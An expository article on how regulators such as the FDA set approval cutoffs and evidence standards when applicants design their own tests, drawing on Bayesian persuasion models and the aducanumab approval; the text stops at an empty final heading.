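# Setting approval thresholds and minimum evidence standards when applicants design their own tests

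## What the regulator decides and what the applicant controls

An approval threshold is the strength of evidence at which a regulator lets a product onto the market. A minimum evidence standard sets how many studies the regulator needs before it will rely on the evidence, how large they must be and how they must be run. Both are harder to set when the applicant, the company that wants the approval, designs, pays for and runs the tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, decides whether to approve medicines largely on the basis of trials that the manufacturer has carried out. Developers of AI models also do most of the testing of their own products.

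*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) describes a drug regulator that wants effective treatments to reach patients and ineffective ones to stay off the market, and a company that wants authorisation as widely and as quickly as possible. This conflict does not depend on fraud. A company can run an honest trial and report every number, but still choose the honest trial most likely to end in approval.

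In an approval decision, the regulator announces its rule, the applicant designs and runs a test, the applicant reports the result, and the regulator approves or refuses. In the FDA example from *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024), the agency issues guidelines with a statistical threshold, the company submits its trial evidence, and approval lets the company sell its product. A test can be a clinical trial, a laboratory experiment or any other evaluation. For most of what follows, two numbers describe a test: the share of good products that pass and the share of bad products that pass.

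### The basic terms

Suppose 30 of 100 products up for approval are good, meaning they meet the regulator's standard. The prior is the probability that a product is good before testing, here 0.3. All 100 products are then tested, and 27 of the good ones and 7 of the bad ones pass. The posterior is the probability that a product is good given its result. Of the 34 that passed, 27 are good, so a pass raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.79. Only 3 of the 66 that failed are good, so a fail lowers it to under 0.05.

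Power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect is there. In this test it is 27 out of 30, or 90%. The significance level is the highest accepted chance that a product with no effect passes, here 7 out of 70, or 10%. Statisticians usually apply it through a p-value, which is the chance that a product with no effect would produce a result at least as favourable as the one observed. The product passes if its p-value is below the significance level. FDA's draft guidance for companies, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), gives the conventions for drug trials as a significance level of 2.5%, counting only errors in the drug's favour, and power of 80% or 90%.

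The significance level is different from the false-positive share, which is the proportion of approved products that are bad. If the regulator approves everything that passes the test above, the false-positive share is 7 out of 34, or about 21%, although the significance level is 10%. The gap comes from the prior; if only 5 products in 100 were good, about two-thirds of those that passed the same test would be bad. FDA makes the same distinction in its draft. It treats a false positive in a Bayesian analysis (one that starts from a prior and updates it) as an error rate among positive conclusions, whereas the conventional error rate assumes that the drug has no effect.

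The regulator also has to decide how likely a product must be to be good before it approves it. Its indifference point is the posterior probability at which approving and refusing are equally valuable. If refusing is worth 0, this point equals the loss from approving a bad product divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from approving a good one. It is 0.5 when the loss and gain are equal, and it rises as the loss grows relative to the gain. In an example from *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026), the loss is 3 and the gain is 1, so the indifference point is 3/4. FDA's draft leaves room for this kind of reasoning. It lists several ways to set a success criterion, including weighing the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of turning down an effective one.

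The approval cutoff is the strength of evidence at which the regulator approves, stated as a posterior or a p-value. It need not equal the regulator's indifference point. Commitment means fixing the cutoff before the applicant designs the test and keeping to it after seeing the result. If a regulator has promised to approve only when the p-value is below 0.025, and the result is 0.03 for a drug it thinks probably works, a committed regulator refuses, while one without commitment approves whenever the posterior has reached its indifference point, whatever it announced earlier. A regulator can also commit to more than a cutoff. The one in *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) commits to a minimum posterior of 1/2, which is its indifference point, and to a quota on how often it will approve.

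### What an applicant does with a free choice of test

Suppose a product has a prior probability of 0.3 of being good, and the regulator gains 1 from approving a good product and loses 1 from approving a bad one. The regulator hasn't committed to a stricter standard, so it approves if the posterior probability that the product is good is at least 0.5. The applicant wants approval whether or not the product is good, and may choose any test. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, solved this problem using a courtroom example in which a prosecutor chooses the investigation, a judge convicts or acquits, and the defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty. The judge scores 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so the cutoff is again 0.5.

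The applicant's best choice is a test that all good products and 3/7 of bad products pass.

1. With no evidence the regulator refuses, because 0.3 is below 0.5. A failed test therefore costs the applicant nothing that it had. It can let a fail be as damning as it likes, and put all its effort into making passes frequent and just convincing enough.

2. Every good product should pass. Failing a good product would throw away an approval, and it would also make a pass less convincing, since fewer of the products that pass would be good. On this point the interests of the two sides coincide.

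3. Letting bad products pass is a trade. Each one that slips through is an extra approval, but it dilutes the group that passes. In 1,000 applications, 300 products are good and pass. The regulator will approve the passing group as long as at least half of it is good, so the applicant can add up to 300 bad products out of 700. That is the 3/7. At 301 the posterior falls below 0.5 and the regulator refuses the whole group.

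4. A more elaborate test, with several grades in place of pass and fail, cannot do better. Posteriors can move up or down with the result, but their average, weighted by how often each occurs, has to equal the prior. If a share q of applications ends at a posterior of 0.5 or higher, those applications alone contribute at least 0.5q to an average of 0.3, so q can be at most 0.6. The best test reaches that ceiling: 60% of applications end at exactly 0.5 and the other 40% at zero.

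The applicant wins approval 60% of the time, although the product is good only 30% of the time, and half of the approved products are bad. Per 1,000 applications, the regulator gains 300 from the good products it approves and loses 300 on the bad ones, which leaves it as well off as if it had refused every application without reading any evidence.

| Test | Good products that pass | Bad products that pass | Posterior after a pass | Applications that win approval | Regulator's net gain per 1,000 applications |
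|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything passes | 100% | 100% | 0.30 | none | 0 |
| Reveals the truth | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 30% | 300 |
| Applicant's best test | 100% | 3/7 (43%) | 0.50 | 60% | 0 |
| Slightly too lenient | 100% | 50% | 0.46 | none | 0 |

The regulator makes no mistake in any of this. It knows that the applicant built the test to maximise approvals, it knows the pass rates, and it updates correctly. In the language of statistics the applicant has chosen a test with 100% power and a significance level of 43%, and the regulator, who takes each result on its merits, has no reason to turn a pass away. (At exactly 0.5 it could as well refuse; Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that it then does what the applicant prefers. If it refused, the applicant would let through slightly fewer bad products and win approval just under 60% of the time.)

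Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that two features of the example hold for a wide class of such problems. The regulator is certain it is right when it takes the decision the applicant likes least, and the evidence only just justifies approval when it approves. If the prior is below the cutoff, the applicant's approval rate is the prior divided by the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, a prior of 0.4 would bring approval 80% of the time, and an applicant with a prior of 0.5 or more would need no test. The applicant has this opportunity because the decision is yes or no. In another of their examples, a politician can pick a policy anywhere on a scale and adjusts it smoothly to the evidence. The lobbyist then does best with either a study that reveals everything or no study at all, depending on how far its interests match the politician's.

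A real company can change the pass rate of bad products by choosing whom to enrol, what to compare the product with and how carefully to run the study, though it cannot set the rate to an exact figure such as 3/7. Trials meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an existing one are a clear example. FDA's 1998 guideline on trial statistics, known as E9, warns that many flaws in the design or conduct of such a trial tend to push the result towards finding no difference, which is what the company hopes to find.

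### What the result assumes

In Kamenica's (2019) *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, the applicant picks the test, the regulator sees which test it picked, and then the product's quality and the test result are determined. The regulator needs to see the design because it can't interpret a pass without knowing how often bad products pass. Drug trials fit this order fairly well, since companies submit the design to the FDA before the trial starts.

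The applicant reports the result truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this the commitment assumption, which is different from the regulator's commitment to a cutoff. The assumption often fails after approval. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) describes how Merck delayed releasing data from post-approval trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems, and how GSK concealed trial evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could cause suicidal thoughts in teenagers.

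Arieli and Stewart show that an applicant can keep its advantage even when the regulator suspects hidden tests. In their model, the applicant tests in private and discloses whichever results it likes, and the regulator does not know how many tests it could run. In their example, the prior probability that a product is good is 0.5, and the regulator approves if that probability reaches 3/4. An applicant known to have exactly one test would design it so that a third of bad products pass, and would win approval two-thirds of the time. If the applicant can run two tests on average, the regulator demands a stronger result from any single test, so the applicant designs one that only a fifth of bad products pass. It then repeats that test as often as it can and reports one pass if it gets any. Overall, a third of bad products still pass, and the approval rate is still two-thirds. Disclosure rules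 alone therefore do not return the applicant's gain to the regulator, at least when the regulator is already this wary of hidden tests. This finding does not extend to forged results, which the model rules out.

Testing is free in the example, so every applicant tests. Real trials cost money, and an applicant with a 60% chance of approval will run one only if it costs less than 60% of what approval is worth. So any rule that lowers the chance of approval may leave some good products untested.

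Both sides also start from the same prior. In practice, companies usually know more about their own products from internal research, as *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* stresses, and when they do, the decision to apply already carries information. The assumption that any test is possible, even one that reveals the whole truth, is less demanding than it looks because, as Kamenica and Gentzkow point out, a "good" product can be defined as one that would pass the most informative test available.

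### The regulator's levers

The regulator in the running example does nothing except read the result and act on it. In practice it can act earlier.

The regulator can move the cutoff. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models a regulator that picks a p-value threshold to balance wrong approvals against wrong refusals, anticipating how the threshold will change who applies and what they report. A regulator that can commit to a cutoff above its indifference point can do better than the zero gain in the table.

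The regulator can ask for more than one study. In American drug law, how many studies are needed falls under the requirement of "substantial evidence". In the running example, requiring more studies achieves little by itself. If the regulator still approves at a posterior of 0.5, an applicant who must run two independent tests can make each lenient enough that about 65% of bad products pass it, and 3/7 of all bad products will then pass both.

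Required design features limit how far the applicant can loosen a test. FDA's E9 guideline calls for random assignment of patients to treatments, blinding (keeping patients and staff unaware of who receives which treatment), a sample large enough to give a reliable answer, and an analysis method specified in the protocol (the study plan). It also notes that high power is in the company's own interest, as in the example, where the applicant chose 100% power unprompted. So when a test measures whether a product works, the regulator has more reason to worry about bad products passing than about good products failing.

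The regulator can also agree on the protocol with the applicant before the study begins. FDA says that it and the company discuss the criteria for a trial's success, and it expects the company to specify them in advance.

The regulator can also prescribe the test, in whole or in part. Su, Subramanian and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Trials*, study two-phase trials, with approval again at a posterior of 1/2. The applicant designs phase one, and its outcome determines which of two prescribed tests the product faces in phase two. If one of these tests is uninformative, the applicant does as well as it would with complete freedom. It designs phase one so that the products it wants approved go to the uninformative test, and the informative test receives only products whose quality phase one has already revealed.

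## Setting the approval cutoff before the test is designed

In the running example, the regulator gains nothing because the applicant designs its test for a cutoff of 0.5. Now suppose the regulator announces, before the applicant designs its test, that it will approve only at a posterior of c or higher, and the applicant believes this. The rest of the example stays the same.

The applicant again passes every good product and as many bad ones as the cutoff allows, so the regulator approves 0.3/c of all applications. A share c of the approved products is good, so each approval is worth c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1 to the regulator on average. The regulator's value per application is therefore 0.3/c × (2c − 1) = 0.3(2 − 1/c).

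| Cutoff c | Bad products that pass | Applications that win approval | Regulator's net gain per 1,000 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 60% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 29% | 50% | 100 |
| 0.75 | 14% | 40% | 200 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 33% | 267 |
| 1 | 0% | 30% | 300 |

Every good product passes in every row, so the whole gain comes from the applicant letting fewer bad products through, which it does out of self-interest. Its old test passes 300 good products and 300 bad ones in every 1,000. If the applicant keeps that test when the cutoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the regulator will refuse all 600. If it tightens the test so that the 300 good products and only 100 bad ones pass, it loses 200 approvals but keeps the other 400.

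A cutoff of 0.75 achieves two-thirds of the possible gain, and raising it further to get the rest is risky. A cutoff of 1 requires a test that never passes a bad product, which no real trial can guarantee. If the best test an applicant can run leads to a posterior of 0.8, a regulator with a cutoff of 0.9 approves nothing and loses all the good products. When tests cost money, a very high cutoff can also stop applicants from testing at all.

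The regulator can make its promise depend on which test the applicant chose as well as on the result. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2023) analyses two such promises. In one, the regulator names the most informative test that the applicant can run, judges that test's result on its merits, and refuses any application based on another test. This gives the regulator the best payoff that the available tests allow, provided it is right about which tests are available. If the applicant can't run the named test, it will be refused whatever it does.

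The other promise is a quota, which fixes the share of applications that the regulator will approve. In the running example, a lenient test gains the applicant nothing under a 30% quota, because if 60% of applications pass, the regulator approves only half of them. Bergemann and colleagues show that a quota gives the best worst-case protection to a regulator that knows neither how biased the applicant is nor which tests it can run. In their model, the applicant shares the regulator's aims but also has a stake in how often approval happens, so once the quota fixes that frequency, the applicant prefers the more informative test. A company that cared only about approval would have no reason to prefer one test over another. If the applicant's interests may differ from the regulator's in any way, the best quota falls to the one suited to the least informative test. In the running example, that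 could mean approving nothing, since the regulator refuses when it has no evidence.

Bergemann and colleagues also show how much a regulator can lose by judging each result on its merits without committing to a cutoff in advance. Suppose the prior is 0.6. The regulator would approve without evidence, so the applicant supplies none, and the regulator gains 200 per 1,000 applications. A test that revealed the truth would have gained it 600. They find that in the worst case the loss equals the entire value of full information.

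### The temptation to relax the cutoff

Suppose the regulator has announced a cutoff of 0.75, and an applicant's test result puts the posterior at 0.6. Approving is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and refusing is worth 0. The applicant has already designed and run the test, so a refusal can no longer improve it. If only this application mattered, the regulator should approve.

An applicant who foresees this will design for 0.6 from the start. Its approval rate rises from 40% to 50%, and the regulator's gain falls from 200 to 100 per 1,000 applications. The same reasoning applies to a result of 0.55, or any other result above 0.5. If applicants expect the regulator always to do what is best at the time, they will design for 0.5, and the regulator's gain will return to zero.

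A refusal protects the quality of later tests. If one concession leads all later applicants to design for 0.5, the regulator loses 0.2 on each of their applications, as much as it gained from the concession. Refusing is therefore the better policy if more than a couple of applications are still to come. It is harder to defend in public, though, because the people who want this product are known, while the future losses are spread over products nobody has tested yet.

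A statute can make a cutoff more credible because the officials who face the temptation can't repeal it. American drug law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, but it doesn't specify a posterior probability or p-value, so officials still decide how much evidence is substantial. Published guidance can be more exact, but the FDA can revise it and does not treat it as binding.

Reputation can also help hold an agency to its cutoff. Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of drug regulation at the FDA, traces much of the agency's authority to its standing with audiences such as companies, doctors and politicians. An agency that values this standing has a reason to refuse the product with a posterior of 0.6. But outsiders see only the trial report and the decision, not the posterior, so an agency that has relaxed its cutoff can say that the evidence was stronger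 than its critics thought. Advisory committees and government auditors make this harder because they look at the same evidence or at the agency's records, although neither can decide the application.

### Aducanumab

In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, Biogen's antibody for Alzheimer's disease, which removes amyloid plaque from the brain. *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space* (Dickson, Hennessey and colleagues, 2023) describes the evidence. Biogen ran two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, which enrolled 3,285 patients with early disease. It stopped both early for futility, because interim results made success look unlikely, and only 55% of patients completed them. When Biogen reanalysed the data, patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined more slowly than those on placebo, with a p-value of 0.012 on the main measure, but ENGAGE had failed on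 that measure.

FDA's clinical reviewers called the effect in EMERGE robust and thought the results supported full approval. Its statistical reviewers disagreed and questioned whether EMERGE still counted as an adequate and well-controlled study with a positive outcome. An outside advisory committee recommended against approval by an overwhelming margin in November 2020, according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease*.

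The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 through a different route, its accelerated approval pathway. This pathway allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement expected to predict benefit to patients. The FDA used plaque reduction as the surrogate but had not asked the committee whether it qualified. It gave Biogen nine years to complete a trial to confirm the benefit. By September 2021 three committee members had resigned.

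The pathway was lawful, but the FDA changed which standard applied after seeing how the drug did against the first one. For a company planning its next trial, this may have much the same effect as the agency breaking its own rule. A regulator with several routes to approval can relax its cutoff by switching between them.

Part of the defence of aducanumab is an argument for keeping commitments. The trials tested two doses on several measures, and in 2015 the FDA agreed in writing to the order of the tests. As Dickson and colleagues read the protocol, a failure at the low dose ended testing for that dose only. The FDA's statistical reviewers took it to end testing for the high dose too, so they counted none of EMERGE's three secondary results as significant, though all three were under Dickson and colleagues' reading. If that reading is right, the reviewers held Biogen to a stricter rule than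 the one the agency had accepted.

Their other main argument is that the four clinical measures together show a benefit. They combined the measures across both trials and found that the high dose slowed decline by 20%, with a p-value of 0.0003. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the calculation assumes a correlation of 0.3 between the measures within a trial, while Dickson and colleagues themselves put the figure in earlier trials at about 0.5. Using 0.5 raises the p-value to roughly 0.002. That would still be strong evidence if Biogen and the FDA had chosen this analysis beforehand, but Dickson and colleagues, who work for the company Pentara, chose it after the results were public.

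One can also defend the decision without claiming that the trials proved a benefit. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), explains that accelerated approval does not require applicants to demonstrate a drug's clinical benefit beforehand. For a disease with few treatments, refusing a drug that works is a serious loss, so the indifference point may be low. Approval could then have been the better choice for patients at the time, even if it made the FDA somewhat less credible to later applicants.

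Critics answer that the evidence was poor even for a low cutoff. Four of the committee members who voted no said that ENGAGE could not be ignored. The review *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer's Disease* objects that Biogen relied on analyses devised after the fact, which are suited to forming hypotheses, not to deciding whether a drug works. It also notes that the first approval covered all Alzheimer's patients, although the trials had enrolled only those with early disease.

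Howard, a clinician at University College London, says in *The controversy around anti-amyloid antibodies for treating Alzheimer's disease* that approving aducanumab lowered the standard for later drugs. The inspector general's review suggests otherwise, at least on how the FDA handles applications. HHS OIG looked at 24 accelerated approvals and had concerns about three, including aducanumab. For the other 21, it found a consistent approach with no formal scientific disputes, according to Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025). But the harm the model predicts is weaker tests by later applicants, which a review of how the FDA reached its decisions can't detect. Lecanemab, a later antibody against amyloid, is a single counterexample, since it succeeded in its own trial.

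The review does show how much outside scrutiny depends on records. The FDA's files listed 13 meetings with Biogen about aducanumab, which is no longer on the market, while congressional investigators found at least 40, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Watchdog flags flaws in FDA's fast-track drug approvals*. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) reports that the FDA accepted a recommendation to keep better records but rejected one to set criteria that would send more applications to its internal accelerated approval council. Congress had already changed the law in 2022 to require, among other changes, that the confirmatory trial start before the FDA grants accelerated approval, according to AJMC (2025), a managed-care journal.

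### When applicants can manipulate the result

In the running example, a higher cutoff works because the applicant can meet it only by designing a more informative test. An applicant who can secretly manipulate the result has another way to meet it. Some carmakers, for instance, installed software known as a defeat device, which cut a vehicle's emissions during tests and let them rise again on the road.

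In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) ask what test a regulator should design when the applicant can make a product look better than it is, at a cost that grows with the size of the lie. In one of their examples, product quality is spread evenly from −3 to 2, and a product complies if its quality is at least 0. Approval is worth 1 to the applicant. Faking an improvement of size d costs the applicant k × d/(1 + d), where a higher k makes faking more expensive.

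The best test sets the pass mark above 0, because with a mark of 0 the maker of a product just below it could fake a pass for almost nothing. With k = 2 the right mark is 1, because faking a rise from 0 to 1 costs exactly what approval is worth. The maker of a product at −0.2 would have to spend 1.09, which is more than approval is worth, so it doesn't try. A product at 0.4 complies but falls short of the mark, so its maker spends 0.75 to fake a pass. As a result, the regulator approves every compliant product and refuses all others. Perez-Richet and Skreta call faking by the makers of compliant products "productive falsification", and prove that the best test has to induce it.

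When faking is cheaper, the regulator has to accept some errors:

| Cost of faking (k) | Pass mark | Compliant products approved | Products just short of compliance approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 13% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 13% |

At k = 1.3, even the highest possible pass mark is too weak a deterrent, because the maker of a product just short of compliance can fake a pass at a cost of 0.87. The regulator therefore approves 13% of such products when their makers test honestly. This gives the makers as much as they could gain by faking, and the model assumes that they then stay honest. At k = 1, makers of very bad products would also find it worthwhile to fake a pass, so the regulator has to reject a fifth of compliant products to make a pass less valuable. If faking costs nothing, the regulator can't learn anything from any test.

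In this model, the regulator chooses the test. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that once the regulator has committed to a test, also committing to an approval rule adds nothing, because the test already determines how often each product is approved. A regulator that lets applicants design the test doesn't have this control, so committing to a cutoff in advance still matters.

Commitment also matters when testing continues over time. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who keeps a worker on probation and can change the test at every moment. A bad worker can imitate a good one, at some loss to himself. If the employer can't commit to her future tests, she mostly uses tests that produce only one kind of news, either passes that lead to hiring or failures that lead to firing. If she can commit, she keeps the same test throughout, even when she is almost certain whether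 the worker is good.

The best cutoff to commit to in advance can even be lower than the one the regulator would choose afterwards. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun, in *Testing under Information Manipulation*, study a decision-maker who announces a pass mark to applicants who know whether they are good and can secretly work to raise their scores. Bad applicants make less effort when the mark is very low, because they will probably pass anyway, and when it is very high, because extra effort hardly helps. In one example, with marks running from 0 to 1, a bad applicant's effort is 0.25 at a mark of 0.5 and 0.16 at a mark of 0.2 or 0.8.

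The decision-maker can discourage manipulation by moving the mark away from the middle in either direction. When most applicants are bad, the mark is already high, and the best commitment is stricter than the mark that would be best once the scores are in. When most are good, the best commitment is more lenient than that mark, which also leaves applicants better off. These results hold when the main concern is effort by bad applicants. If most of the effort comes from good applicants trying to prove themselves, the decision-maker wants to encourage it, so the best commitment is more lenient when most applicants are bad and stricter when most are good.

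Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun suggest that this could be relevant to the FDA's breakthrough designation, which is given to drugs whose early results suggest a large improvement over existing treatments. The FDA has approved some of these drugs even though later trials showed little efficacy. A lenient standard for promising drugs might discourage their makers from manipulating results, but Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun leave whether it does to empirical research. The approvals also fit a simpler explanation, that the FDA relaxed its cutoff after seeing the results. A lenient standard can discourage manipulation only if companies know about it before they run their trials.

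## Checking that applicants will still run the tests

When tests are free, the regulator in the running example does best with the strictest cutoff a test can reach. Now suppose approval is worth 100 to the applicant and a test costs 40, whatever its design. With a cutoff of c, the applicant wins approval with probability 0.3/c, so it expects to earn 100 × 0.3/c from testing. This covers the cost of the test only if c is 0.75 or lower. If the regulator announces a cutoff of 0.8, the applicant expects to earn only 37.5, so it doesn't test. The regulator then gets no evidence and approves nothing.

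| Cost of the test | Highest cutoff at which the applicant tests | Applications that win approval | Regulator's net gain per 1,000 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30% | 300 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 40% | 200 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 50% | 100 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 60% | 0 |

At a cost of 60, the applicant will test only if the cutoff is 0.5 or lower, and at 0.5 the test is worth nothing to the regulator. If the test costs more than 60, the regulator can get evidence only by approving products that are more likely to be bad than good, so it does better without any applications.

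Setting the cutoff slightly too high is much worse than setting it slightly too low. When the test costs 40, the regulator can gain at most 200 per 1,000 applications. It gains 171 with a cutoff of 0.7 and nothing with a cutoff of 0.8.

A regulator rarely knows what a test costs each applicant. If costs are spread evenly between 20 and 60, the best cutoff is 0.75. Half of the applicants then run the test, and the regulator gains 100 per 1,000 potential applications. With a cutoff of 1, it gains only 75 because three-quarters of applicants drop out. With a cutoff of 0.6, it also gains 75 because more bad products get through. Even the best cutoff leaves some products untested, so a regulator shouldn't treat every lost application as a sign that its standard is too strict.

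### When the applicant can stop partway

A company usually buys research in stages, and can give up if early results are poor. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) model research as a noisy stream of public evidence that tends to drift up if the product is good and down if it is bad. The applicant pays for as long as the research continues, and both sides discount the future, valuing a payoff less the later it comes.

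The model builds on the statistician Abraham Wald's 1945 solution for a single person who both pays for the research and makes the decision. That person approves when the probability that the product is good rises to an upper level, and gives up when it falls to a lower one. Henry and Ottaviani split these choices between the applicant, who decides when to give up, and the regulator, who decides whether to approve.

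A higher approval cutoff makes the applicant give up sooner, because it has to pay for more research and is less likely to reach the cutoff. The table below shows the model's solution for the running example, without discounting. Approval is worth 100, and research is expensive enough that an applicant facing a cutoff of 0.75 expects to spend about 15 on it.

| Approval cutoff | Probability at which the applicant gives up | Applications that win approval | Good products that win approval | Regulator's net gain per 1,000 applications |
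|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 53% | 88% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 40% | 80% | 80 |
| 0.75 | 0.14 | 26% | 65% | 130 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 12% | 35% | 95 |
| 0.95 | 0.28 | 3% | 10% | 30 |
| 0.97 | never starts | none | none | 0 |

Every good product passed at every cutoff when tests were free. If applicants have to pay for tests, a strict cutoff also keeps out some good products, because their makers give up after unlucky early results. The best fixed cutoff is about 0.78.

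Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements. Under applicant authority, the applicant can apply only once, and the regulator must approve or refuse on the evidence available then. The regulator approves at its indifference point of 0.5, so the applicant stops its research as soon as it reaches that point. As research costs and discounting shrink towards zero, the applicant's payoff approaches the one Kamenica and Gentzkow found for an applicant who can choose any test.

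Without commitment, the regulator can respond to an application by waiting for more research. At a posterior of 0.5 it will always wait, because approving is worth nothing to it and the applicant pays for the research. It keeps waiting until the loss from delaying a probably good product outweighs the value of further evidence. In the running example there is no discounting, so the regulator loses nothing by waiting and always wants more evidence, and an applicant who foresees this never starts testing.

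With commitment, the regulator announces a cutoff and approves as soon as the evidence reaches it. Henry and Ottaviani prove that, whenever research is worth starting, the best such cutoff is lower than the one the regulator would use without commitment. Suppose that without commitment it would use 0.9. At that level, the benefit of more evidence just offsets the harm from delay, so the regulator loses almost nothing by approving slightly earlier. A slightly lower cutoff also leads some applicants with poor early results to keep testing, and some of their products turn out to be good. Commitment therefore benefits both the regulator and the applicant, who can reach approval more easily.

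Commitment lowers the cutoff here, whereas it raised the cutoff when tests were free. This is because an uncommitted regulator can now keep asking for more evidence. In the earlier example, the regulator could only accept or refuse a finished test, so without commitment it approved at 0.5. In both cases, the best cutoff to commit to is above the indifference point, but not so high that the applicant gives up too early.

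The uncommitted regulator has this power because an applicant that doesn't do more research has to abandon the product. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2021) point out in *Keeping the Listener Engaged* that many outcomes would be possible if the applicant could pause its research without abandoning the product. In their model, the party receiving the evidence also has to spend time and effort processing it, and can decide at any moment. The receiver may then expect too little evidence to be worth waiting for and decide at once, so no persuasion takes place. This model fits a salesperson and a customer better than a regulator, which normally waits for an application before it decides.

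Henry and Ottaviani match their three arrangements to the history of American drug law. In the early twentieth century, companies decided when to market a drug, and doctors judged it on the available evidence. Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed some 106 people. The FDA then gradually gained the power to ask for more evidence. The 1962 amendments, which followed the birth defects caused by thalidomide, allowed the FDA to set standards before research began. The match is loose, since today's FDA can still ask for more evidence after seeing the results, or change the standard, as it did for aducanumab.

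### When a stricter standard is bad for society

The regulator in these examples counts only the benefits and harms to the people who use the product. Henry and Ottaviani also ask which arrangement is best for society, adding the applicant's gain from approval and subtracting what it spends on research. If research is free and nobody discounts the future, commitment is best, because it leads to no wrong approvals or refusals.

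When research is expensive enough, applicant authority is better. An applicant tends to give up too soon because it ignores what a good product would be worth to everyone else. A strict cutoff makes it give up even sooner. The regulator ignores what approval is worth to the applicant, so it turns down some products whose total value is positive. Once research costs pass a certain level, even approving at the regulator's indifference point is stricter than is best for society. If both sides discount the future heavily, applicant authority is better however much research costs.

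This conclusion depends on giving a company's profit the same weight as its patients' health. When Henry and Ottaviani add a price that patients pay to the company, applicant authority is better only if the price is above a certain level. A regulator that considers only patients is reluctant to approve when the price is high, even though the payment is just a transfer from patients to the company. The result is therefore a better argument for a regulator that counts all the costs and benefits than for letting companies decide when the evidence is sufficient.

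A regulator that does count everything may want a stricter standard than it would apply if it couldn't commit in advance. If the price is high, a company will keep researching an unpromising product because the reward for success is so large. The regulator can discourage this by committing to a higher cutoff. If the prior is low enough, it should set the cutoff so high that the research never starts.

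The FDA can also stop such research directly. Companies need its permission before they test a new drug on people, and it put 8.9% of the 1,410 applications it received in 2013 on hold, though it later let about half of those proceed. Henry and Ottaviani also cite a 2017 *New York Times* report that about 1,000 trials of cancer immunotherapies were under way and had become difficult to recruit patients for. When patients are scarce, a trial of a poor drug may enroll patients needed to test a better one, and the company running the trial has no reason to take that into account.

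### Lowering the cutoff after bad news

A fixed cutoff wastes an opportunity when the applicant is about to give up. Suppose the cutoff is 0.75 and the evidence has fallen to 0.14, where the applicant would stop testing and leave the regulator with nothing. If the regulator lowers the cutoff to 0.6, the applicant will continue until the evidence falls to 0.10. For some products, the evidence will recover and reach 0.6, and each of these approvals is worth 0.2 to the regulator on average.

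McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, derives the best rule of this sort. The regulator keeps its cutoff fixed until the applicant is about to quit, then lowers it just enough to keep the research going. The regulator lowers the cutoff again each time the evidence reaches a new low, never raises it when the evidence improves, and refuses the product if the evidence falls to a fixed floor. In the running example, the regulator gains 130 per 1,000 applications with a fixed cutoff of 0.8, and about 165 if it starts at 0.8 and follows this rule with an evidence floor of 0.08.

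These reductions are consistent with the earlier warning about relaxing the cutoff after seeing the result. That warning concerned an applicant that had finished testing, whereas McClellan's applicant has to do more research to benefit from a lower cutoff. Each reduction leaves the applicant no better off than if it had quit, so it gains nothing from reaching the point where the cutoff is lowered. The regulator can also publish the whole schedule in advance.

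A drawback of the rule is that products approved after a long struggle have met a lower cutoff, so a larger share of them are bad than of products approved quickly.

A regulator can apply a rough version of this rule by letting a company run a second trial after a failed one and requiring the same result as before. The failed trial still counts against the product, so passing the second trial leaves a lower posterior than passing the first would have. McClellan also gives the example of Alzheimer's drugs, for which the FDA proposed in 2018 to drop one of its criteria for a successful trial after many failures had discouraged investment. He acknowledges that these failures involved many different drugs, while his model follows a single one. An agency that had simply given in to pressure would also be expected to make this proposal, so it is weak evidence that the FDA follows such a rule.

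McClellan's rule changes when the applicant knows more about its product than the regulator does. The regulator can then offer a fast track, with a low initial cutoff for applicants who say their product is promising. If the evidence falls to a set level, the applicant leaves the fast track and faces a higher cutoff. An applicant with private doubts expects this, so it has less reason to exaggerate. The regulator has to be able to commit to this penalty, because it would prefer a lower cutoff once the evidence has fallen.

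McClellan sees a similar pattern in the FDA's expedited programmes, where the agency requires less evidence at first and can remove a drug if later results are disappointing.

### Evidence on stringency and innovation

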